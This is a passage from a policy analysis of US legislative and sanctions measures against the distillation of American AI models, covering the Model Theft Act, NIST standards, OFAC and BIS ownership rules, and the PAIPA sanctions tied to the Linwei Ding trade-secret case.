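The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 in April, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*. Such a vote usually means that a bill faces little opposition, but the House does not have to take up every bill that a committee approves. Huizenga therefore tried to attach it to the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for decades and which often includes smaller bills.

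The June text was an amendment to that year's defence bill, H.R. 8800. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) identifies the bill with the committee print named in Huizenga's draft. Members could offer only the amendments that the Rules Committee had chosen. On June 30, the House rejected the first set of rules for the debate by 224 votes to 198. It adopted a second set on July 21, by 214 to 211.

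The Model Theft Act seems never to have reached the floor. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, the party's guide to the floor debate, lists a different amendment under Huizenga's name, about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. The House passed the defence bill on July 22 (Office of the Speaker, *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

House and Senate negotiators could still have added the Model Theft Act when they reconciled their versions of the defence bill. They had not released the final text by December 4, when Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include three other measures on China. Two of these, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, concern AI chips, and the third, the Match Act, concerns the machines that make them. Lau and colleagues list a fourth bill, the BLADE Act, among those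 that lawmakers had circulated for inclusion. The Model Theft Act appears in neither account, so the final defence bill probably does not contain it.

If so, H.R. 8283 will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and a member would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control the House, but the bill could still return, since the committee's Democrats also voted for it. The AI Overwatch Act would put more pressure on the accused developers than the Model Theft Act would have at first, because it aims to stop Chinese AI companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, whether or not they have copied anything.

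### What critics would change

Maldonado wants Congress to pass the bill, but only after amending it. She mainly objects to its reliance on terms of service, which often forbid conduct that poses little or no security risk. Congress could meet this objection by deleting the clause on breaking terms, removing the word "contractual" from the clause on access controls, and requiring both false accounts and a substantial scale. The amended bill would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, but not the Canadian start-up.

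Huizenga in effect answers that the sanctions are discretionary. Officials with limited staff are unlikely to freeze a small company's assets over a few thousand questions. This is a fair reply about asset freezes but not about the public list, because Commerce must name everyone its assessments identify as a recent attacker, however small the attack.

Maldonado's second concern is the evidence for that list. She expects Commerce to rely on AI companies' disclosures without independently checking them, and fears that it will wrongly accuse some organisations. The companies also have a commercial interest in seeing a cheaper rival on a government blacklist. The bill sets no standard of proof, and it forbids Commerce to publish a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission. Maldonado would require a public summary of the evidence against each company that leaves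 out classified sources and methods. The bill's supporters have not really answered her. The closest the bill comes is requiring Commerce to examine the strengths and weaknesses of detection methods, but Commerce could publish the list without acting on its findings.

She also wants explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group linked to the think tank FDD, argues that the bill does not burden innovation because it already separates authorised distillation from theft. The bill does describe training with the owner's permission as legitimate.

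But this protects only researchers who have permission. There is little public evidence on how much of a model's ability distillation transfers. If a provider's terms forbade training on its model's answers, a professor in Seoul who wanted to measure this would need the consent of a company with a stake in the result. Security testers have a similar problem, since the purpose of their work is often to get around a developer's restrictions. Even if nobody ever sanctioned a researcher, universities outside the United States might well avoid such projects.

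The best argument for the bill, made by FDD Action, is that US chip controls have held back Chinese developers, and that distillation lets them get round the controls by copying American models instead of building their own. FDD Action is right that a developer who distils can spend less on computing, but it goes too far in suggesting that distillation replaces building a model, because the developer still has to do pretraining. It also wants sanctions to make an attack cost more than it yields, but the Entity List vote would miss the companies that have gained most from distillation so far unless Congress corrected the clause.

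Maldonado's last point concerns the US government. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for models free of usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98 percent of militarily relevant requests. She worries that this creates pressure to train around the refusals. She accepts that distilling a model the government has lawfully bought or licensed is quite different from using fraudulent accounts, and thinks Congress should say so. The bill could not apply to American agencies, but stating the difference would still help American diplomats, whom Chinese officials could otherwise accuse of condemning a method that the US government uses.

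### Standards instead of sanctions

A second bill addresses the same problem but imposes no penalties. Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, and George Whitesides, a Democrat from California, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on October 22, 2026, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. It went to the House science committee. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to agree with industry on a definition of "AI distillation attacks" and then develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them.

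NIST would have 180 days after enactment to begin work on the standards, but no deadline for completing them. It would have to publish them within a year of establishing them. The bill would also set up a roundtable of AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) lists the bill's countries of concern as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Companies with headquarters or parents in those countries could not take part in the work.

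In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors said staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The Model Theft Act's sponsors would agree, but their bill would penalize distillation after the fact, while the standards would make it harder to do. Better defences work against copiers with no American business, which sanctions would hardly affect, and they do not require officials to prove in public who was behind an account.

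The standards' weakness is that they are voluntary. The largest developers already have strong reasons to protect their models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation by April, according to The Straits Times. The standards would probably help smaller developers more, along with the cloud companies that resell access to models and may know less about who is using them. Leaving the definition to NIST and the industry is also risky because participating developers might propose one based on their own terms of service, which is the feature of the Model Theft Act that Maldonado most wants to remove.

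The two bills could work together. Maldonado recommends that NIST develop standards for detecting extraction and tracing who is responsible, whether or not sanctions succeed. If developers recorded suspicious activity in the same way, Commerce could compare different companies' accusations before naming anyone.

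## Reaching affiliates by ownership

The Entity List identifies companies by name, as the Model Theft Act's list of attackers would, and a company can register a subsidiary under a new name within days. If penalties applied only to the named companies, a sanctioned developer could keep renting servers and collecting payments through a company in Singapore or Dubai. OFAC and BIS have both tried to prevent this by extending restrictions to affiliates based on ownership. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule has been in force for years. BIS adopted much the same rule for the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later.

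### How OFAC counts to 50

When OFAC introduced its rule in 2008, it treated an unnamed company as blocked only if a single blocked person owned at least half of it, according to *There Is a New 50 Percent Rule*, a post on a sanctions lawyer's website. A company in which two blocked persons each held 30 percent was therefore not automatically blocked. In 2014 OFAC began adding the stakes together. Under its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests*, published that year, a company is blocked if blocked persons own "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly, 50 percent or more" of it. This applies even if OFAC has not named the company or does not know that it exists, and American banks must freeze the company's money as they would its owners'.

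At each step in a chain of ownership, OFAC asks only whether blocked persons own at least half of the company. If they do, OFAC counts all the shares that company holds in other companies, and otherwise it counts none of them. It does not multiply the percentages along the chain, as an accountant would to work out an indirect stake.

Suppose X, a blocked person, owns 50 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B. A is blocked because X owns half of it, and B is blocked because A owns half of it, although X is entitled to only 25 percent of B's profits. The chain can be any length. A company five such steps from X is still blocked, although X is entitled to only about 3 percent of its profits.

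Direct and indirect stakes add up. If X is blocked and owns 50 percent of A and 10 percent of B, and A owns another 40 percent of B, then X's direct 10 percent and indirect 40 percent total 50 percent, so B is also blocked.

Smaller stakes at the top do not block companies further down. Suppose X owns 25 percent of A and 25 percent of B, and A and B each own half of a third company, C. X is entitled to 25 percent of C's profits, as in the first chain. But neither A nor B is blocked, so their shares in C do not count as blocked ownership, and Americans may deal with C. OFAC has published examples like these for banks and exporters. Likewise, C would not be blocked if X owned 49 percent of a holding company that owned all of C.

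### Ownership counts, control does not

The 50 Percent Rule "speaks to ownership, not control", as the Association of Certified Sanctions Specialists puts it. A blocked founder could own 30 percent of a company in shares that carry most of the votes, and so choose its directors and run it, but the rule would not block the company. A few sanctions programmes, such as the one on Cuba, also cover companies that a blocked party controls without owning half of them.

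A company is blocked automatically if a blocked person owns half its shares, but not if that person only controls it. This is probably because a bank clearing thousands of payments a day can look up who owns a company's shares much more easily than it can judge who makes the decisions there. OFAC does advise caution with companies in which a blocked person has a large minority stake or some other form of control, because it may name them later. Both PAIPA and the cyber sanctions order let officials designate a company that a thief controls without owning, but officials must make that decision for each company.

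A blocked owner can get around the rule by selling down to 49 percent, if the sale is real. In an advisory on sham transactions, described by the law firm Davis Polk, OFAC says it has "encountered numerous instances" of blocked persons moving property into trusts, investment vehicles or companies that hide their continuing interest. OFAC defines an interest in property very broadly, including future and contingent interests. A founder who sold 2 percent to a brother, with a private agreement to buy it back, would probably still have an interest in those shares. Banks therefore can't always rely on the share register, which makes the rule harder to apply.

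### A fine over an unlisted customer

In October 2026 Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, settled with OFAC and the Justice Department over sales to MMZA, a Russian missile manufacturer. OFAC did not put MMZA on its sanctions list until June 2022, three months after the sales ended. But it had listed Almaz Antey, the state-owned defence company that owned most of MMZA, in July 2014. MMZA was therefore blocked throughout the sales, according to the National Law Review's *Sanctions Due Diligence Failures Lead to OFAC Settlement*.

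In March 2018, Extreme's Russian subsidiary took over customer accounts from another American company's Russian business. One of the contracts named MMZA, but Extreme's compliance team missed the connection to Almaz Antey when it reviewed the contract. The Russian subsidiary then dealt directly with MMZA while recording a different company as the end user. The compliance team checked all nine purchase orders in OFAC's case, seven of which contained MMZA's email addresses or delivery address. In 2020 Extreme asked about the military connections of a customer whose website the distributor had supplied. The distributor gave the recorded end user's website instead, and Extreme approved the orders.

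OFAC settled with Extreme for about $1.53 million and gave credit for the criminal fine. Together, OFAC and the Justice Department collected just over $2 million, more than four times what Extreme had earned from the sales. OFAC had halved its starting figure because Extreme reported itself. The Justice Department considered the report too late because a news organisation was about to publish the story, but it did not bring charges.

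Extreme's Russian staff hid the customer's identity from the compliance team, according to Diaz Trade Law's *DOJ’s First “Near-Miss” NPA* (2026), and OFAC called the violations egregious because the company had ignored so many warning signs. Still, the sales were illegal only because of who owned MMZA. An American cloud company that sold to an unlisted subsidiary of a blocked AI developer would be in the same legal position, and OFAC could fine it even if nobody had lied.

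### The Affiliates Rule

Before September 2025, BIS applied an Entity List entry to the listed company and to any part of it that was not "legally distinct", such as a branch office in the same country. A separately incorporated subsidiary was not covered unless BIS had listed it too, and even an ordinary sales office was not covered if it was in another country. Suppliers could sell American goods to these subsidiaries and offices for their own use, but could not lawfully send goods through them to the listed company.

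BIS objected to this in the Federal Register because listed companies could create new foreign companies faster than officials could list them, and each addition required another published rule. The Affiliates Rule therefore extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company that listed companies own "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate, 50 percent or more". It did the same for a separate list of military end users and for certain parties on OFAC's list. BIS adopted OFAC's method of counting ownership, so the sums above give the same results.

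Entity List entries differ in severity, so BIS chose to apply the strictest owner's terms to companies with more than one listed owner. In its example, company A needs a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and officials presume they will deny it. Company B needs a licence only for items on the control list, and officials judge each application on its merits. If A owns 35 percent of a third company and B owns 15 percent, the third company gets A's terms. It would get the same terms if the stakes were reversed. Footnotes pass down in the same way, so if even one listed owner's entry carried footnote 4, the restriction on the whole company would cover foreign-made chips.

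Suppliers often know that a customer has a listed shareholder without knowing how large the stake is. The Affiliates Rule added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, that required them to find out. If they couldn't, they had to apply for a licence as if they were selling to the listed owner. A supplier that didn't know about the listed owner could also be liable, although BIS would consider this when setting the penalty.

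The rule left exporters to check who owned their customers, because they could no longer rely on searching the government's combined screening list for a name. BIS argued that they should already be checking ownership to comply with OFAC's rule, and that commercial databases would help. It expected the change to the Entity List to add only 170 licence applications a year. That seems low for a rule covering every majority-owned foreign subsidiary of every listed company, unless BIS assumed that most suppliers would stop selling rather than apply.

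A subsidiary could ask to be excluded, but the committee can change an entry only by unanimous vote. BIS also temporarily permitted trade with some joint ventures, including many whose other partner was from the United States or a friendly country. By its terms, that permission expired on December 1, 2025. If the rule came back unchanged, these joint ventures would have no relief.

A Federal Register notice suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027, when the US–China trade truce also ends. If BIS does nothing before then, the rule comes back into force.

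The suspension of the Affiliates Rule covers the part of the regulations that contains Red Flag 29, so the duty under that red flag seems to be suspended too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says the duty continues, which seems to be a mistake. Exporters must still follow up older warning signs that a customer is buying for somebody else.

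### Naming subsidiaries one at a time

While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS has to list subsidiaries by name, as it did before the rule. The largest such effort concerned Huawei. BIS listed the company in May 2019 with 68 affiliates outside the United States, then added 46 more that August and another 38 a year later. It had to research each one, and Huawei could set up others in the meantime.

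BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries, including Inspur Taiwan and Inspur Software, until March 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that some of them had helped the group get around the restrictions on the parent. Under the Affiliates Rule, exports to any subsidiary at least half owned by Inspur would have needed a licence from the day BIS listed the parent.

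Listing affiliates by name has some advantages. A supplier only has to search for a name, and officials can leave out a subsidiary that presents no risk or list a subsidiary without its parent. In November 2026, BIS listed Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, without listing Alibaba. Neither the old practice nor the Affiliates Rule would extend that listing to Alibaba or to the other companies it owns.

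### Tests based on headquarters

For advanced chips, the licence requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so BIS does not have to list either company. BIS adopted this test to stop companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The test covers buyers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

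The data-centre rule of November 19, 2026 uses the same test for rented computing. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing developer counts as Chinese, even if a Singaporean manager signs the contract and pays from a Singapore bank.

Suppliers must obtain information about whether a data centre's customers are under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies in the restricted countries. Holland & Knight takes this to mean that BIS considers control as well as ownership when it identifies the ultimate parent. If so, this rule would reach a founder who holds 30 percent of the shares and most of the votes, although OFAC's rule does not.

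The rule also covers computing that somebody else uses on a Chinese company's behalf. BIS says the older chip control always worked similarly, so a shipment to a Malaysian data centre needed a licence if a Chinese company was going to use more than half the computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS told companies that had read the control more narrowly to report their own violations.

A headquarters test is much harder to avoid than a list, since a new subsidiary has the same ultimate parent as the old one. A developer could instead try to move its headquarters. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes Manus, a Chinese AI start-up with its headquarters in Singapore. Whether such a company still has a Chinese ultimate parent depends on who owns or controls it. Moving does not necessarily end the Chinese government's control over it. The government barred Manus's co-founders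 from leaving China and then blocked the company's sale to an American buyer.

The test does not specifically punish copying, and it covers only advanced chips and the computing they provide. It does not cover office computers, software, bank loans or access to American models.

### American models in Singapore

Chinese groups can also buy access to American AI through their foreign subsidiaries. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*. The blacklist is the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of ties to China's military. It limits what the Defense Department may buy but does not stop anyone from selling to the listed companies, so the sales were legal.

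OpenAI said it blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can monitor them, because "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". It had also suspended API users connected with Alibaba over suspected distillation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, in effect a private version of the ownership test.

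The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares this with the spyware trade, in which companies set up subsidiaries abroad to get around export controls at home. When Israel restricted the spyware maker QuaDream, for example, QuaDream reached European customers through a company outside Israel. The think tank suggests starting with a wider version of the Affiliates Rule and requiring sellers of AI services to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

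The current Affiliates Rule does not apply to companies on the Pentagon's list. Even if BIS put Alibaba itself on the Entity List and revived the rule, a Singapore subsidiary could probably still use ChatGPT, because BIS has published guidance that using software remotely is not an export. Congress or BIS would have to extend export controls to remote use before an ownership rule could limit access to models.

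Checking ownership also helps only when customers give their real names. In a letter to the Senate banking committee in mid-2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is almost twice as many exchanges as it had attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined in February. Anthropic's ban on Chinese subsidiaries, the strictest of the three companies' policies, did not prevent the alleged activity.

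### One group under each rule

A hypothetical corporate group illustrates how these rules differ. A Beijing developer has distilled an American model. A Chinese parent company owns 80 percent of the developer, and a Beijing investment fund owns the other 20 percent. The developer owns all of a Singapore subsidiary, which rents servers and collects payments from foreign customers. The developer also owns 30 percent of a joint venture in Malaysia, the Singapore subsidiary owns 20 percent, and a Malaysian telephone company owns the other 50 percent.

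The table shows what would happen if US officials penalised only the developer. The two Entity List columns cover ordinary American goods, assuming the listing applies to everything subject to the EAR. The last column covers advanced chips, for which controls can apply without a listing.

| Company | OFAC blocks the developer | BIS lists the developer, Affiliates Rule suspended | BIS lists the developer, Affiliates Rule in force | Headquarters test for chips |
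|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Blocked | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Singapore subsidiary | Blocked | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Malaysian joint venture | Blocked | No licence needed | Licence needed | Depends on control and on whom it works for |
| Chinese parent | Not blocked | No licence needed | No licence needed, but caution advised | Licence needed |
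| Beijing investment fund | Not blocked | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |

The joint venture is a close case. OFAC would add the developer's 30 percent to the Singapore subsidiary's 20 percent, which counts in full because the subsidiary is itself blocked, for a total of exactly 50 percent. The Malaysian partner's half-owned company could then no longer make dollar payments through American banks, although it had copied nothing. If the partner bought one more percentage point from the developer, the total would fall to 49 percent and the joint venture would no longer be blocked, provided the sale was genuine.

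At present the Entity List would affect only the developer. The Singapore subsidiary could buy American storage systems and network switches for its own use, and the supplier would break the law only if the goods were actually meant for Beijing. If the Affiliates Rule returned in January 2027, the subsidiary and the joint venture would both need licences on the same terms as the developer.

The headquarters test covers the parent and the fund because they are Chinese, whether or not they were involved in the copying. The joint venture is harder to classify because each partner owns half. BIS might decide that the Malaysian partner controls it. But if the joint venture rented chips to train models for the developer, that computing would still count as provided for a Chinese company.

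Both ownership rules extend restrictions only from an owner down to the companies it owns, so they do not reach the developer's parent. The parent could keep its dollar accounts, raise money from Americans and collect dividends from its other businesses. It could also move the developer's engineers and model into another company that it owns. Americans could not deal with the developer through the parent, and BIS advises suppliers to be careful with the parents of listed companies, but the parent could still do business on its own account.

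Officials could name the parent, which owns 80 percent of the developer, instead of the developer, and so reach everything below the parent. But they would need grounds for sanctioning the parent, and if it were a group like Alibaba, they would also be restricting large businesses that had no part in the copying.

The fund avoids sanctions for the same reason as the parent, and would even if it owned a larger share. Designating the fund instead would not extend sanctions to the developer, because the fund's 20 percent stake is less than half. Start-ups often have many investors and no majority owner, so there may be no single owner whose designation would automatically extend to them. To penalise the people who paid for the copying, officials have to designate each of them, which requires evidence of what each one did.

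## Reaching funders, agents and account sellers by what they did

PAIPA lets the State Department penalise people and companies connected to a theft, however small their share in the thief's business. The department can name anyone who gave the theft significant support, and any entity that a thief or supporter owns or controls or that has acted for either. It can also name the chief executive and directors of any company it has identified as a thief or supporter. In October 2026 it used the Act against MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture firm, over what the department described as a seed investment in Linwei Ding's start-up.

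### What each ground requires

In the U.S. Code, the word "knowingly" appears only in the clause on the theft, where it covers people who should have known as well as those who did. The clauses on supporters, on controlled companies and agents, and on executives don't mention knowledge.

The support clause covers those who have provided "significant financial, material, or technological support for" a theft, or goods or services "in support of or to benefit significantly from" it. The grammar leaves it unclear whether the supplier or the thief must benefit. A Hong Kong company might store stolen files for a fee and never ask what they are. Read literally, the clause covers the company if the service was significant. The company's lawyers would argue that nobody can support a theft without knowing about it. Officials would reply that Congress wrote "knowingly" into the previous clause but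 not this one, and American courts usually treat such an omission as deliberate.

The clause's one real limit is that the support must go to the theft, not just to the thief. Under PAIPA, a bank that gives a thief an ordinary mortgage has not supported the theft. Other sanctions programmes are often wider. In an Iranian weapons case, for example, the U.S. Treasury designated the chairman of a Hong Kong company for supporting Iran's defence ministry itself, and then designated the company because he owned or controlled it or it acted for him.

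The ground of ownership, control or agency applies only to entities. If an individual works as a thief's agent, officials have to name that person as a participant or a supporter instead. Officials can name a company on this ground if the thief controls it or if it acted for the thief, even if the company did not know what the thief had done.

The Act is strictest with executives. It covers any foreign chief executive or board member of an entity named for theft or support, whether or not they took part or benefited. Even a director who joined the board a year after the theft is covered. Like any individual the report names, these executives face a mandatory asset freeze and visa ban. This ground does not cover executives of companies named only as subsidiaries or agents.

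### Ding's conviction and sentence

Ding needed no technical skill to copy Google's files. He pasted material into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, according to Freedom Bunker's *US Blacklists Sam Altman’s Old Y Combinator China Pick* (2026), a partisan commentary that also quotes the State Department's fact sheet on the sanctions. A colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in the United States to make him appear to be at work while he was in China.

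At trial, his lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors had not shown that he intended to use them for his company or for China. On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

The espionage counts, unlike the theft counts, required prosecutors to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality" (roughly, an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns or controls). Jurors heard that he had applied to a Shanghai government talent programme and promised to help China reach international standards in computing power. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on the espionage counts, ruling that the evidence did not prove he intended to help the Chinese government, as distinct from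 Chinese companies. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, though he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and about $198,000 in restitution to Google. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

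In July, John Moolenaar had introduced a bill that would remove the distinction between foreign companies and their governments, on which the espionage counts failed. The bill would treat a company based in a country that the United States has designated a foreign adversary as an instrumentality of that country's government, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft* (2026). Prosecutors could then win an espionage conviction by proving that a defendant intended to help a Chinese company. The bill could not change Ding's case, because Congress cannot widen a crime retroactively.

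The acquittal did not prevent sanctions, because PAIPA requires no link to a foreign government. The State Department's announcement cited only the seven theft counts. If Ding won his own appeal, the department would lose its best proof that a theft took place.

### Five designations

The State Department's October 19 press release did not describe the five entities individually, as the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions pointed out in *October 19, 2026* (2026). A separate fact sheet gave reasons.

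Shanghai Zhisuan was developing a software platform for training AI models. The department named it for the theft itself, saying it had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, the Associated Press reported. This was the easiest of the five cases because Ding, the company's founder and chief executive, plainly knew where Google's files had come from.

MiraclePlus, founded by former Microsoft executive Lu Qi, is the successor to the Chinese programme of the American start-up investor Y Combinator. According to the fact sheet, Ding applied to MiraclePlus's incubation programme on Zhisuan's behalf, "touting his experience with and knowledge of Google's technology and internal systems", and claimed that Zhisuan could replicate Google's AI infrastructure. MiraclePlus then gave seed capital in exchange for an ownership stake. As described, this fits the ground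 of significant financial support.

This ground is difficult because of the timing. Ding had uploaded most of the files by April 2023, and Zhisuan dates from that year, so seed money for the company can have paid for little or none of the copying. The department may treat building a business on the files as part of the theft, count Ding's final download in December 2023, or rely on the words about helping someone to benefit from a theft. On any of these readings, people who finance a thief after the copying is done can be supporters, and PAIPA reaches much further into ordinary investment than its wording suggests. Officials could instead say that MiraclePlus benefitted from the theft through its stake, but they might then have to show that it should have known.

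OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) marks the other three entities as linked to MiraclePlus, which suggests that OFAC designated them because MiraclePlus owned or controlled them or because they acted for it. Two are venture funds that MiraclePlus manages, set up in June 2020 and October 2022. The 2020 fund wholly owns the third, Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan Enterprise Management Center. Outside investors normally own nearly all of a venture fund, so OFAC's 50 Percent Rule would probably not have extended from MiraclePlus to the two funds, but control was enough under PAIPA.

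The State Department named no individuals. Ding was in the United States, outside the Act's reach. The department could in principle have used the ground for executives to name MiraclePlus's foreign managers or directors.

MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan. According to The Straits Times, it said that the sanctions came without prior communication, that it was in talks to have them lifted, and that it expected to settle the matter through "candid communication". Venture firms usually invest through their funds, so the denial might be true of the management company but false of a fund. The reported statement does not distinguish between the two.

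OFAC put the five on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List instead of its main list of blocked persons, so a bank that checked its customers only against the main list would miss them. The entries for the MiraclePlus funds still block all their property and forbid all transactions with them except the import of goods. They also impose the four lesser measures that the State Department had chosen for Operation Zero. China Money Network mistakenly described the penalties as non-blocking because of the list OFAC used.

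OFAC softened the effect with two general licences, which permit anyone to carry out certain transactions. One allows Americans to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus and its three affiliates until January 19, 2027, but does not cover Zhisuan, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). The other permits under PAIPA whatever OFAC's cyber sanctions regulations already allow or exempt, so the Treasury does not have to write separate exceptions for a law that the government has used only twice.

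### A 7 percent stake and the 50 percent threshold

MiraclePlus usually pays $300,000 for a 7 percent stake, according to Freedom Bunker. If Zhisuan got those terms, blocking MiraclePlus alone would not have blocked Zhisuan under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule. That would have taken eight blocked investors with stakes of that size.

By acting on conduct, the State Department went from a start-up to its minority shareholder, and through that shareholder to two funds with stakes in companies that had nothing to do with Google's files. It also treated the investment as "significant". If the investment was $300,000, which is tiny beside the cost of an AI supercomputer, the department probably judged it by its importance to a company with no other money, or counted the help that came with a place in the programme.

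MiraclePlus has backed well-known start-ups, including SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for other companies, and the robot maker AgiBot. Both are considering listings in Hong Kong. The sanctions do not block either company unless blocked persons own at least half of it. But an American fund cannot legally buy their shares from MiraclePlus, and a bank selling AgiBot's shares to Americans would have to make sure none came from a blocked fund. If a start-up paid MiraclePlus a dividend in dollars, an American bank might have to freeze the payment.

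The two funds, Miracle Plus RMB Fund I and II, probably raise their money in yuan, judging by their English names. They may have few American investors and little need for American banks. Freedom Bunker expects the sanctions to be more symbolic than crippling, which seems right for these funds. The same sanctions would do far more harm to a Singapore or London fund with dollar accounts and American pension money.

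### Sellers of disguised accounts

An account seller opens accounts in bulk using false details and resells them, or passes its customers' questions through accounts it controls. Its customers may include both students in Shanghai who want to use Claude and laboratories collecting training data.

PAIPA could apply to an account seller only if the customer's distillation was theft of a trade secret. If the State Department accepted that theory, a company that had supplied most of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February complaint would have given significant support, and officials would not need to show that it knew what the accounts were for. The Model Theft Act, a bill written specifically for account sellers, would punish them only if they acted "knowingly and intentionally", so PAIPA could treat them more harshly.

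Two earlier cases are partial precedents. King & Spalding reads the designation of Operation Zero's affiliate in the United Arab Emirates as a sign that sanctions may extend to companies that facilitate a theft without taking part in it. That reading goes slightly beyond the case, because the State Department designated the affiliate on the basis of ownership or control. Zhou Shuai, the Shanghai data broker whom the Treasury blocked in 2025, is a closer precedent because he sold access as well as data. But his access came from hacking, while an account seller offers accounts that the model's owner opened after being lied to.

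Officials would have the strongest case against a seller that advertised accounts for collecting training data, or that kept supplying the same laboratory with new accounts each time the model's owner closed a batch. If the seller was a company that worked for one developer, officials could also name it as the developer's agent once they had named the developer. For an individual seller, they would rely on the ground that covers providing support.

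Designation would do little to a small seller who takes yuan or cryptocurrency and can reopen under another name. It would matter more to an established company that resells access to many American services and needs to stay on good terms with the companies that provide them.

### Cloud hosts and other service providers

Anyone who copies a model also needs computers, and often uses someone else's. In *Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group*, the U.S. Treasury designated Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, for its role in several intrusions that officials attributed to Flax Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The announcement tied the company to the intrusions themselves, whereas a data centre that rents the same machines to thousands of customers is much further removed from what any one of them does.

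The use of the host's machines also matters. If a laboratory in Beijing sent its disguised questions through servers in Malaysia, the Malaysian host provided a service used in the copying. If the laboratory rented processors there only afterwards, to train its own model on the answers, the host helped it profit from the copying. PAIPA's phrase about benefitting from a theft may cover that, and the State Department's treatment of MiraclePlus suggests that it would read the phrase broadly. Running stolen weights on the host's machines is similar, but easier for officials to act on because nobody would dispute the theft.

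A host usually cannot see what its customers' programs do, and privacy terms may forbid it to look. The support clause makes no exception for this. In practice, officials would probably want to show that someone had warned the host and that it had kept serving the customer. The clause could even reach an American cloud company's foreign subsidiaries. PAIPA treats a foreign branch of a US company as American but does not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad, which appear to count as foreign.

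Agents who set up companies and hide their owners are another possible target. On October 21, two days after the MiraclePlus designations, the Treasury sanctioned a law firm based in Panama and Greece. According to Steptoe, the Treasury alleged that the firm had helped create and manage corporate structures for ships that carry Iranian oil in breach of sanctions. The Treasury acted under an order about sectors of Iran's economy. Under PAIPA, officials would have to connect the agent's work to the theft, for instance by showing that the agent's shell companies had bought the accounts.

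### A parent that ordered or used the copying

Unlike the 50 Percent Rule, PAIPA can reach a developer's parent company, but only for the parent's own conduct. If the parent's managers told the developer to copy an American model, the parent engaged in the theft. If it paid for the accounts or lent the engineers, it supported the theft. If it put the copied model into its own shopping or office software, it benefitted from the theft.

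The benefit ground is the most useful to officials, because they can see a company's products but not its internal orders. It is also the least certain, because the Act applies to a person who "has knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a theft, and the commas leave room to argue that "knowingly" does not apply to the benefit. On that reading, a parent could be liable because its shares in the developer had risen in value. The more natural reading is that Congress wanted some knowledge in both cases, since it would be odd to punish someone who benefitted unknowingly but not someone who took part unknowingly. Even then, the "should have known" standard would be easy to meet for a parent that appoints the developer's directors.

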